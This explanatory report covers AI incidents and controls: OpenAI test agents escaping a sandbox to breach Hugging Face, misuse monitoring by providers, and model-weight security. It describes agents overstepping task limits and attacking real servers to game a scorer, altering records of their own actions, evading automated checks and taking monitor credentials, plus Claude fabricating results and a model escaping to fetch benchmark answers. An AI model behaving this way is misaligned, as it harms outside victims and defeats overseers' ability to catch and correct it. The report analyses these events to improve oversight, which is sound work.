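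Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13 by cancelling the stolen credentials, rebuilding the affected servers and closing the weaknesses the agents had used. It couldn't switch the agents off, because they ran on someone else's machines and it didn't know whose.

The alert on July 19 concerned OpenAI's own network, which the agents had also broken into. It arrived at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a machine outside their sandbox. Deciding sooner that afternoon to stop the runs would have prevented much of the damage inside OpenAI, but it would have been too late to protect Hugging Face.

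Stopping everything that used the research model took longer. OpenAI owned all the copies and reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by July 23, but six days later it found a version it had missed, which few people were using, and shut that down too.

Ending the runs didn't undo what the agents had done either, and other agents could still make use of it. On July 19, agents running on a different research model came across keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. On July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

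### Why nobody stopped the tests sooner

The belief that a company can shut down an agent in its own laboratory was correct in OpenAI's case. The agents had found ways out of the sandbox, but this did not enable them to keep running once staff ended their runs. For weeks, OpenAI could have shut them down but didn't, because the people who could have done so didn't understand what was happening.

The first problem was that OpenAI's AI monitors did not cover these tests. The monitors read models' written reasoning, known as the chain of thought, for signs of misbehavior, and OpenAI already used them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on the uses it considered riskiest, where capable models had access to tools, sensitive systems and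 networks. A test in a sandbox may have looked safer because the sandbox was supposed to remove that access, but without monitoring, nobody would notice if the sandbox failed.

Escalation was also poor. One team saw disallowed internet access in May, and responders learned about the agents' messages in June. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident weren't aware of the message board or of what the communication between agents meant. They had a damaged service to repair, and it was reasonable for them to treat the matter as an ordinary security problem because they didn't know about the earlier sightings. If they had known, they would have seen that agents had repeatedly gotten around limits over six weeks.

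It also wasn't clear enough who could stop a run. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is also building tools that would let responders halt every test of a given type at once. An on-call engineer who stops a large test wastes expensive computing time, and colleagues will notice immediately, while the harm from letting it continue may never happen. Without a rule for when to stop, the engineer has good reasons to wait.

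Outsiders could do little about any of this because they didn't know about the tests, and the rules on reporting incidents may not have applied. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents begins when a company puts a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with its research prototype. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act names the incident as an example, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill's reporting duty excludes events during structured testing.

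### What OpenAI's other safeguards might have prevented

OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it uses for customers. It has since tried to work out what difference those safeguards would have made.

OpenAI built a new evaluation of how often a model compromises computer systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. The rate can be more than 100 times lower with the software and standing instructions that customers get than with the short, generic instructions OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary in its technical report.

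If the same hundredfold reduction had applied to the roughly 700 agents that took part in the attack, only seven would have joined. The damage would not necessarily have fallen by the same factor. Seven agents might have been too few to get anywhere, since the agents depended heavily on one another's discoveries, but it took only one agent to find each way in and tell the others.

OpenAI had a reason to leave some safeguards off, since its classifiers block hacking and the test consists of hacking. But an agent can follow an instruction to stay within the task and still try as hard as it can to break its assigned target, so such an instruction could probably have provided much of the protection without spoiling OpenAI's measurements.

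OpenAI also ran its current monitoring system on records of the incident and concluded that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Another safeguard, in which a second model reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that the company checked.

OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, afterwards. It says it used what it had learned from the investigation to improve its monitor's ability to detect this kind of behavior. If the tested system included those improvements, the test was easier than detecting a new kind of incident would be. Wijk and colleagues didn't check the results because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the scope of their work.

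Even if the estimate is accurate, an alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The security tool raised an alert two weeks before the breach, but staff decided to carry on.

### How the agents behaved

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analyzed about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

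Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours they found another way to produce the answers, but they expected the automated scorer to check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer so they could trick it. OpenAI's scorer didn't check the method and would have accepted the answers they already had.

OpenAI didn't tell the agents to attack Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company left its exact prompt out of its report. But Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions clearly told each agent to use only one specific vulnerability in its target. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task, but usually went ahead. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should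 continue," one wrote. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset.

No agent alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of those agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, or that they had no way to do it. Giving test agents an obvious way to report a problem would take little effort, and a single report on July 8 could have stopped the tests. But it would be unwise to rely on agents' reports, since most agents never considered making one.

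The agents often reasoned about how to avoid automated security checks, but rarely about how to avoid detection by people. This is somewhat reassuring about their aims but less so about the controls, because a laboratory running tens of thousands of agents at once relies on automated checks to find out that something is wrong.

In about 7% of the records, an agent had successfully altered the account of its own actions. All the cases the investigators found were small trials meant to help fool the scorer. OpenAI says no such attempt affected the logs its monitors see. These claims are hard to reconcile unless the company and the investigators mean different records. The agents visibly prepared for the changes, so a monitor that followed a whole run could have caught them.

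None of this required an agent that wanted to survive. Several agents risked ending their own runs to get information for the others, and some did end them. The models in Schlatter and colleagues' experiments interfered with their own shutdown. Nobody was trying to shut down OpenAI's agents, so they had no shutdown to interfere with, but they still did serious damage.

The investigators describe the limits of their work at length. OpenAI chose the period, agreed on the questions in advance and could remove confidential information from the report, though it didn't pay for the work. The records were so long that the investigators had to use AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The counts of messages and agents are probably more reliable than the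 findings about motives, which required more interpretation.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other companies soon reported that their models had also broken into real systems during tests. Meta had one known case, according to CNN, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its cases after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a setup error had connected Claude models to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Because of the setup error, they didn't have to break out of a closed sandbox, as OpenAI's models did. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment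 in its four cases, and OpenAI's incident involved far more cooperation between agents. At both companies, staff wrongly believed the test was isolated, so a laboratory needs to check its sandbox from the outside as well as watch the agents inside it.

### Pausing unless someone can show it's a false alarm

OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted its weights and restricted access to them. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. These steps disrupted its training, but OpenAI could enforce them easily because it had the only copies of the weights and controlled the training.

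OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Simple detectors run constantly and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions in detail. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. That is a lot of money for a large laboratory, and a competitor that skipped the monitoring could run more experiments on the same chips.

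The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system finds something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The June test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop, whereas the new rule would have stopped it unless someone could show that it was safe to continue. The rule also makes the decision easier for an on-call engineer, who can point to it if the pause turns out to be unnecessary.

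A one-hour response would have been fast enough in July, because the agents took more than 11 hours to go from first getting data from a Hugging Face server to running their own commands on one. But they made some decisions much faster. One agent announced a risky plan on the message board and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. More capable agents, or agents that started with better access, could do a great deal of harm in an hour.

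The main drawback of the fully automatic shutdown that OpenAI wants is false alarms, which are likely to outnumber real ones because most agents behave well. Suppose a laboratory runs 20,000 agents and 20 of them do something dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others will raise 18 real alarms and about 100 false ones. People who have to judge all 118 within half an hour will probably become careless and may dismiss a real one. If a computer pauses all 118 instead, the laboratory temporarily loses about 100 harmless runs, or 0.5% of its test.

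That drawback seems acceptable inside a laboratory, because a paused test can resume and nobody outside the company depends on it. Automatic shutdown is harder to justify for a customer's agent, which may be halfway through running a payroll. OpenAI has a milder control for such agents, a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user to examine it.

False alarms from safeguards can slow down the people trying to stop an attack, as Hugging Face found during its own investigation. It first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines.

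Automatic shutdown also depends on a monitor that the agents can't fool or disable. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that a model's written reasoning isn't always an accurate guide to its aims. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said the company designs its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in that reasoning. The July agents were mostly open about their intentions, which made them easier to understand afterwards and would have made them easier to catch. They had also obtained credentials for part of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which were among the 956 secrets. A monitor that can shut agents down needs to run on systems that those agents can't reach.

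Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security alone won't prevent another escape. OpenAI is also training its models to stop and ask for clarification when a task is impossible. If that works, fewer agents will try to escape.

Responding quickly to alerts at any hour is a simpler improvement that may matter as much as any of these. The alert of June 27, the incident of July 5, the main intrusion into Hugging Face and the alert of July 19 all fell on weekends, when fewer people are usually at work. Hugging Face has changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI now pages staff around the clock for the most severe alerts, and is working on a way to end a test automatically if they don't answer.

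## The 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic found by monitoring its users

In mid-September 2025, ten months before OpenAI's unmonitored test agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, a tool in which Claude works as a programming agent. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the tool in a hacking campaign to spy on roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

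During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. Its other customers kept using Claude throughout. By then "a handful" of the intrusions had succeeded, and the company has never given an exact number.

Anthropic needed ten days in 2025, compared with five hours to take Fable 5 offline the following June, because it had to work out which of its many accounts belonged to the spies. In June, Lutnick's letter had named the models to withdraw.

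### What the bans could stop

A ban cuts a user off from the model but doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access to victims' networks to other teams for longer operations, and those teams may not have needed Claude. The warnings to victims were therefore needed as well as the bans, because only the victims could change their passwords and repair their systems.

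Investigators also have to decide when to ban accounts. Banning the first one they find alerts the attackers, who may switch to accounts the company hasn't found yet, but waiting until they understand the whole operation gives the attackers more time to steal data. Anthropic banned accounts during the investigation, which was probably right because real organizations were under attack.

Anthropic hasn't published the date of the group's first malicious request, so outsiders can't tell how long the campaign ran before anyone noticed. That delay matters more than the ten days for judging the monitoring.

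### What outside experts disputed

Most of the criticism was about how much the AI had done. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else did. The independent researcher Kevin Beaumont said the attackers hadn't invented anything new. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence.

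Other specialists complained that they couldn't check the account because Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as network addresses, that security companies usually publish so that other organizations can look for them in their own records.

Some of Anthropic's own statements support the skeptics. It reported that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its work. The day after publication, Anthropic also corrected its summary, which had said the attack made thousands of requests per second. At its peak, the attack made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

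Later reports have made the general claim much easier to believe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found every kind of attacker its team investigated, from state services to lone individuals, working in the same way, and this time the company published indicators for a Russian espionage case. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which doesn't sell AI models, reported in November 2026 that AI agents were attacking organizations in several sectors. None of this confirms the 80 to 90% figure for the 2025 campaign, which still rests on Anthropic's word. But a critic who thinks people did most of the work can still accept that the accounts were malicious and that Anthropic was right to close them.

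### How a provider watches its users

Monitoring starts with software because no staff could read everything users send. Besides classifiers, some companies use probes, which are small detectors that examine a model's internal activity while it works. Google says it protects its Gemini models by using classifiers, building safeguards into the model, and disabling malicious accounts.

The 2025 campaign would have been hard to catch by checking requests one at a time, because each looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic says it eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. A provider can therefore learn a lot from an account's overall activity, such as how often classifiers have flagged it, how fast its requests arrive and whether it seems connected to other accounts. Speed alone is weak evidence of misuse, since an ordinary business running an agent may also send several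 requests a second.

Human investigators review the most suspicious accounts. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, they work out what the user was doing, identify the user where the evidence allows, ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve detection. Some leads come from outside partners or public information. In the 2025 case, the investigators also used Claude to analyze the enormous amount of data.

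Human investigators can follow a lead well beyond the message that started it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of Russian accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how staff started with some AI-generated social media posts and eventually found a supposedly Israeli think tank whose operators had hidden their Russian origins. A political post is usually harmless by itself, so a classifier would have been unlikely to flag one.

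After a ban, the provider may warn victims, the police or other companies. Anthropic says it does so "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company.

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned at least 832 accounts for malicious hacking, or more than two a day. Anthropic counts only the cases it could study in detail, so the real total is higher. About two-thirds of the 832 had used AI to help build hacking tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

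Anthropic also scored how dangerous these users were and gave the espionage campaign the maximum of 100. The group stood out for the software it had built around the model, which let the work continue with little supervision. Anthropic notes that the number of hacking techniques didn't set the campaign apart, so a monitor that ranked accounts by the variety of their suspicious requests would have missed its importance.

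Companies also look for misuse other than hacking. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) is mostly about scams and covert influence operations. All of these reports describe misuse that the companies found, so readers can't tell from them how much went unnoticed.

### A million false alarms a day

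False alarms are a bigger problem among customers than in a laboratory's own tests, because few customer requests are malicious. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider receives a billion requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest.

The detector will find 990 of the 1,000 malicious requests. It will also flag 0.1% of the other 999,999,000, or about a million, so only about one flag in a thousand will be real. If each flag took five minutes to check, the provider would need more than 10,000 reviewers working eight hours a day, and a typical reviewer would find a real case about once every ten working days.

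A detector with a false-alarm rate ten times lower would still give the provider 100,000 false alarms a day, so improving the detector doesn't solve the problem by itself.

A second check on the flagged requests helps more. They are only a thousandth of the traffic, so the provider can afford to run a slower, more expensive AI model on them. Suppose this second detector flags 95% of the malicious requests it checks and 1% of the harmless ones.

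| Stage | Malicious requests still flagged | Harmless requests still flagged | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first detector | 990 | About 1,000,000 | About 10,400 |
| After the second detector | About 940 | About 10,000 | About 114 |

The provider loses about 50 real cases but can now do the job with a team of realistic size. The 1% is optimistic, though. Harmless requests that the first detector flagged probably look a lot like attacks, so the second one is more likely to flag them too.

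Counting flags per account also helps separate malicious users from ordinary ones. Suppose the 1,000 malicious requests come from ten accounts sending 100 each, while 50 million ordinary accounts send about 20 each. The first detector will flag a malicious account about 99 times a day and a typical ordinary account about once every 50 days. If reviewers look only at accounts with three or more flags in a day, they'll see all ten malicious accounts and, if false alarms occur at random, fewer than 60 innocent ones.

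Some users are more likely to trigger false alarms because of their work. Someone who defends a bank against hackers may often ask questions that look like hacking, and a novelist writing about a bombing may often ask questions that look like planning one. If one in 10,000 ordinary accounts belonged to such a person, reviewers would have about 5,000 more accounts to examine. That is still far fewer than a million requests, and a reviewer who reads an account's whole history can often tell a defender from an attacker.

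An attacker can get around the three-flag rule by spreading the same 1,000 requests over 1,000 accounts, so that no account gets more than one flag. The provider then has to work out that the same attacker controls the accounts.

A provider's response should depend on how strong the evidence is. Acting on a single flag would block one harmless request in a thousand, which most users would tolerate. Suspending every account after a single flag could cut off nearly a million innocent people a day. Providers therefore have good reason to let software block replies by itself but to require more evidence, and usually a person's judgment, before suspending an account. O'Brien and colleagues' graduated corrections suit this uncertainty better than a single switch.

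### How banned users get back in

A banned user can open another account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports "recidivism" by a probably Russian influence operation that the company had already disrupted. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who replace accounts automatically and pool many of them, so losing one makes little difference.

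Others buy access from a reseller. The provider then sees many people's requests mixed together under the reseller's account and can't easily follow any one person, which weakens the account signals that monitoring relies on. Google Threat Intelligence Group suggests that providers look for the network infrastructure these services use, so they can act against the reseller and not just its customers. Banning one reseller may then cut off many people, because some underground services that advertise their own AI model run on commercial ones, as the group found in February 2026.

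Criminals also steal access from legitimate customers. In one case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, an attacker used a stolen API key for about three weeks to target other organizations. Suspending the account in such a case would punish the company whose key was stolen, so it makes more sense to cancel the key and warn its owner.

SecurityBrief US reports Google's finding that average underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. Bans may have made access scarcer, or more criminals may want it, and the price increase alone is not enough to tell which.

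Attackers can also switch to a model that nobody monitors. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, which it attributes to attackers combining freely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Resold access still passes through a provider's servers, unlike an open-weight model on the attacker's own machine.

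Even an attacker who uses only hosted models can divide the work among several companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some groups use different models at different points in an operation. Each provider then sees only part of the operation, which may look innocent. Companies can partly make up for this by sharing what they find, as Anthropic says it does.

Monitoring is still useful if it makes attackers pay more, lose time or settle for weaker models. Anthropic found only one case of misuse involving its Fable and Mythos-class models between December 2025 and August 2026, an attempt at distillation. This could mean that the stronger safeguards on those models kept criminals away, or that the criminals who used them escaped notice. Where monitoring fails, victims can still defend themselves. Martin reports that the NCSC considers the current attacks easy to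 detect and thinks basic security measures would prevent nearly all of those it has seen.

### The cost to privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and companies paste in confidential documents. A provider that scans all of this for misuse has to process a lot of private material to find a few criminals. In the illustrative example, more than nine in ten of the requests that staff read would come from innocent people, even after the second detector.

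The information can also reach people the user didn't expect, since a provider may give it to the police and a court can demand it. In May 2025, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against the company. Users who know someone might read their conversations may avoid asking about sensitive but lawful subjects. This would especially hurt journalists, security researchers and people living under governments that punish dissent.

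The usual reply is that software does most of the scanning and people see only a tiny fraction of conversations. This is a good answer to the fear that employees browse everyone's chats, but it doesn't help the person whose harmless conversation gets flagged or limit what the company may look for next year. Banks and email services also scan for fraud and spam, but a chatbot conversation can reveal much more than a payment does.

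Providers can make monitoring less intrusive. They can delete unflagged conversations quickly, show reviewers a summary before the full text, and record who looked at what. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts at all. But keeping fewer records makes it harder for investigators to reconstruct a spying operation. Outside audits and a working appeals process would weaken security less, and would also help users the provider had wrongly banned.

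Another reply is that monitoring protects the privacy of people who never used the model. The spies in 2025 were stealing other organizations' data. Anthropic's September 2026 cases include surveillance systems meant to identify and monitor dissidents. Leaving those users alone would have protected their privacy but put many other people's at risk.

Companies are mostly under pressure to report more users to the police. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user in British Columbia over conversations about violence. Staff considered telling the police but decided the case didn't meet the company's threshold. In February 2026 the same person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, and OpenAI later found that the shooter had opened a second account. A high threshold is hard to defend after a case like that. But with a lower one, the police will hear about more people who were never going to hurt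 anyone, and the false-alarm arithmetic suggests there could be many.

People who find all monitoring unacceptable can run an open-weight model at home if they have the equipment and skill. Doing so protects dissidents and attackers equally well.

### Switching off a user

Suspending an account is probably the most common way to stop a harmful use of AI, but people seldom mean this when they talk about an off switch. They usually picture someone turning off a machine that has become dangerous. In the 2025 case, the danger came from the people giving Claude its tasks. Anthropic suspended their accounts and left the model running.

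Anthropic could cut the spies off without their consent because Claude is a hosted model. The lay picture is right about that, but it leaves out the search for the right accounts. If the spies had hidden among thousands of accounts that looked like those of real customers, Anthropic might have had to choose between letting the attack continue and closing Claude Code to everyone. Better monitoring makes that choice less likely.

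## Model weights that are stolen or published

Anthropic could cut off the spies' access to Claude in 2025 because they used it only through accounts, which the company could close. Closing the accounts wouldn't have stopped them if they'd had a copy of the model's weights.

Once a model's weights are stolen or published, the developer can't get them back, because anyone who has the file can copy it again. The most useful controls therefore work while the developer still holds every copy.

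### How Anthropic guards the file

Anthropic introduced stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It wasn't sure the model needed them but couldn't rule it out. Some of the protections make it harder for users to get help with weapons. Others protect the weights from theft, because a thief could run the model without the company's monitoring or safeguards (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

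One of the main controls is two-person approval. An employee who needs access to the weights has to identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person to approve the request. Access expires automatically after a limited time. A hacker who takes over one employee's account would still have to fool a colleague. The rule is less useful against two employees working together, or against a hacker who finds a flaw in the software that enforces it.

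Another control limits how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. Unlike a password, which can be stolen in a fraction of a second, a large model takes long enough to steal that someone may notice the unusual traffic and block it. Anthropic describes this control as more experimental than the rest, which mostly follow good practice at other security-conscious companies.

These are two of more than 100 controls. Company laptops run only approved software, some changes to sensitive code need extra reviews, and decoy systems raise an alarm when an intruder accesses them. About 5% of Anthropic's employees worked on security at the time.

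Anthropic also requires equivalent protection from the partners that run its models. Serving Claude from several companies' data centers makes the model harder to stop by cutting the power and gives thieves more places to look for the weights.

### How long it takes to copy a model

Copying a model takes *Nb*/*r* seconds, where *N* is the number of parameters (the learned numbers), *b* is the number of bytes each parameter takes up, and *r* is the speed at which data can leave, in bytes per second.

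A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. Copying it takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, or about 116 days at 100 kilobytes a second. The table also shows a model the size of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

| Outgoing speed | 1 trillion parameters | 2.8 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 125 megabytes a second (a fast home connection) | 2.2 hours | 6.2 hours |
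| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 3.2 days |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 32 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 324 days |

Whether a given speed is slow enough depends on how quickly the company notices the theft. Suppose the company takes three days. At 10 megabytes a second, a thief copying the smaller model finishes on the second day. At 100 kilobytes a second, the thief will have 26 gigabytes after three days, less than 3% of the file, which isn't enough to run the model. The thief can halve the copying time by compressing each parameter to half a byte, usually with some loss of quality.

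A very low limit on outgoing data is easiest to impose on machines that only store or train models, because machines that answer customers have to send data out all day. If a million people are receiving replies at once, at 400 bytes of text a second each, the servers send out 400 megabytes a second. A thief who could use all of that capacity would have the 1-terabyte model in 42 minutes. A thief who hid the weights in 1% of the traffic would need about three days. So the company also has to check that the data these machines send out contains only replies.

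A limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying model weights out of the building on a disk. A 1-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so ASL-3 also covers office security and the destruction of old storage media.

In 2025 Anthropic called its limits on outbound data preliminary. It expected to lower them over time until even an attacker who had already broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to copy the weights unnoticed. It also thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. That would work for a model in storage, but not for one that customers need to reach.

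### RAND's five security levels

Security specialists often describe weight protection on a five-level scale from a 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level corresponds to a different kind of attacker. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues asked what it would take to keep each kind from stealing a model. They identified 38 ways to attack and estimated which attackers could manage each one, according to a summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

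| Level | Attack that the system can probably withstand | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals for several months, with up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists for a year, with up to $10 million |
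| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts for years, with up to $1 billion |

ASL-3 roughly matches RAND's third level. It covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state hackers who attack many targets at once. It doesn't cover states that single out Anthropic, or employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Those employees are the insiders a company has most reason to worry about, and RAND's third level does include insiders.

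Anthropic left these attackers out because it expected tests to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. This was reasonable for a 2025 model whose main danger was helping people with little expertise. It would be a poor reason to exclude states now, because Mythos 5 is better at hacking than all but the best human experts, and a state that stole it could run thousands of copies.

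### Where companies stand in 2026

In *Security*, a talk for the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker points out that AI companies don't publish their security level on RAND's scale. Some secrecy is sensible because a list of weaknesses would help attackers, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how safe the weights are. The speaker also says that some developers still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects them to move the weights into data centers.

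Probably no leading developer has reached the top level. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to detail its requirements, only appeared in 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the third version of its voluntary safety rules, Anthropic cites RAND's view that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will require help from national security agencies. Anthropic therefore says that a company may be unable to meet the higher requirements alone.

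A model could also steal its own weights. If an AI agent copied its weights to an outside server, the developer couldn't stop that copy by ending the original run. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists weight security alongside sandboxes among the barriers to misbehavior by the company's own models. Many thefts begin with stolen passwords and keys, and OpenAI's test agents read 956 stored secrets in July.

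On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for its next model. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should slow down enough to build AI safely. The essay, as quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, explains that Anthropic wanted better alignment and security "than we had at that time", and gives the security of the weights as one of the two main reasons.

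Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no incident prompted the decision to delay training. The delay doesn't affect models that customers already use. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects that include alignment.

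This is the clearest public sign of where a leading company stands. Anthropic didn't think its security was good enough for the model it was about to train. Improving security before training makes sense because nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet, and better security can't recover them after a theft. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of such a lead, whereas one successful theft could wipe it out. Six weeks is enough to tighten access rules and speed up alerts, but probably not to build new facilities or design new hardware.

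Even if a company guards its model's weights, a rival who learns how the model was trained might be able to build a similar one. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge can't be isolated in one file, because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a short conversation. Rivals can also use distillation, which requires only a model's answers. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The original company has no control over a similar model that a rival builds by either method.

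### What Moonshot removed before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot began offering its Kimi K3.1 Pro model through its own apps and API on October 23, 2026, and published the weights on November 4. For the 12 days in between, the model was hosted, and Moonshot could have changed or withdrawn it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, remarked during this period that "open-weight" still described an intention. After November 4, Moonshot could stop only the copies on machines it controlled.

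Before training its Kimi model, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training text and practice exercises, but kept general programming material. The company said it didn't want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

Moonshot measured the effect by testing how well the model and a version trained without the cuts could find and exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results, along with those of the earlier Kimi K3 and a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek.

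| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. This is unsurprising, because a programmer who is good at finding flaws in order to fix them has most of the skill needed to exploit them, and the same seems to be true of models. To cut the score much further, Moonshot would probably have had to make the model worse at programming, which is what many customers want it for.

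Still, the cuts made a difference. K3.1 Pro would otherwise have been better at this kind of hacking than DeepSeek's model, which anyone could already use. Instead it was slightly worse, so an attacker who already had DeepSeek's model gained little. But Moonshot's standard is relative, which is a weakness. If every developer aims to stay just behind the best existing model, the hacking ability available to everyone will rise whenever the best model improves.

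### Why the choices before release matter most

A hosted model has protections that a downloaded one lacks. The developer's classifiers run on its own servers, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifiers. Any training to refuse dangerous requests does come with the weights, but the new owner can undo it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little more on their own examples. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic wrote that fine-tuning is likely to remove safeguards so easily that a model with public weights might be unable to pass its misuse tests.

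Moonshot's previous model already had weak refusals. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot published the weights anyway. In August, K3 got out of a test sandbox and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot could train the next version to behave better, but it couldn't correct the copies people had already downloaded.

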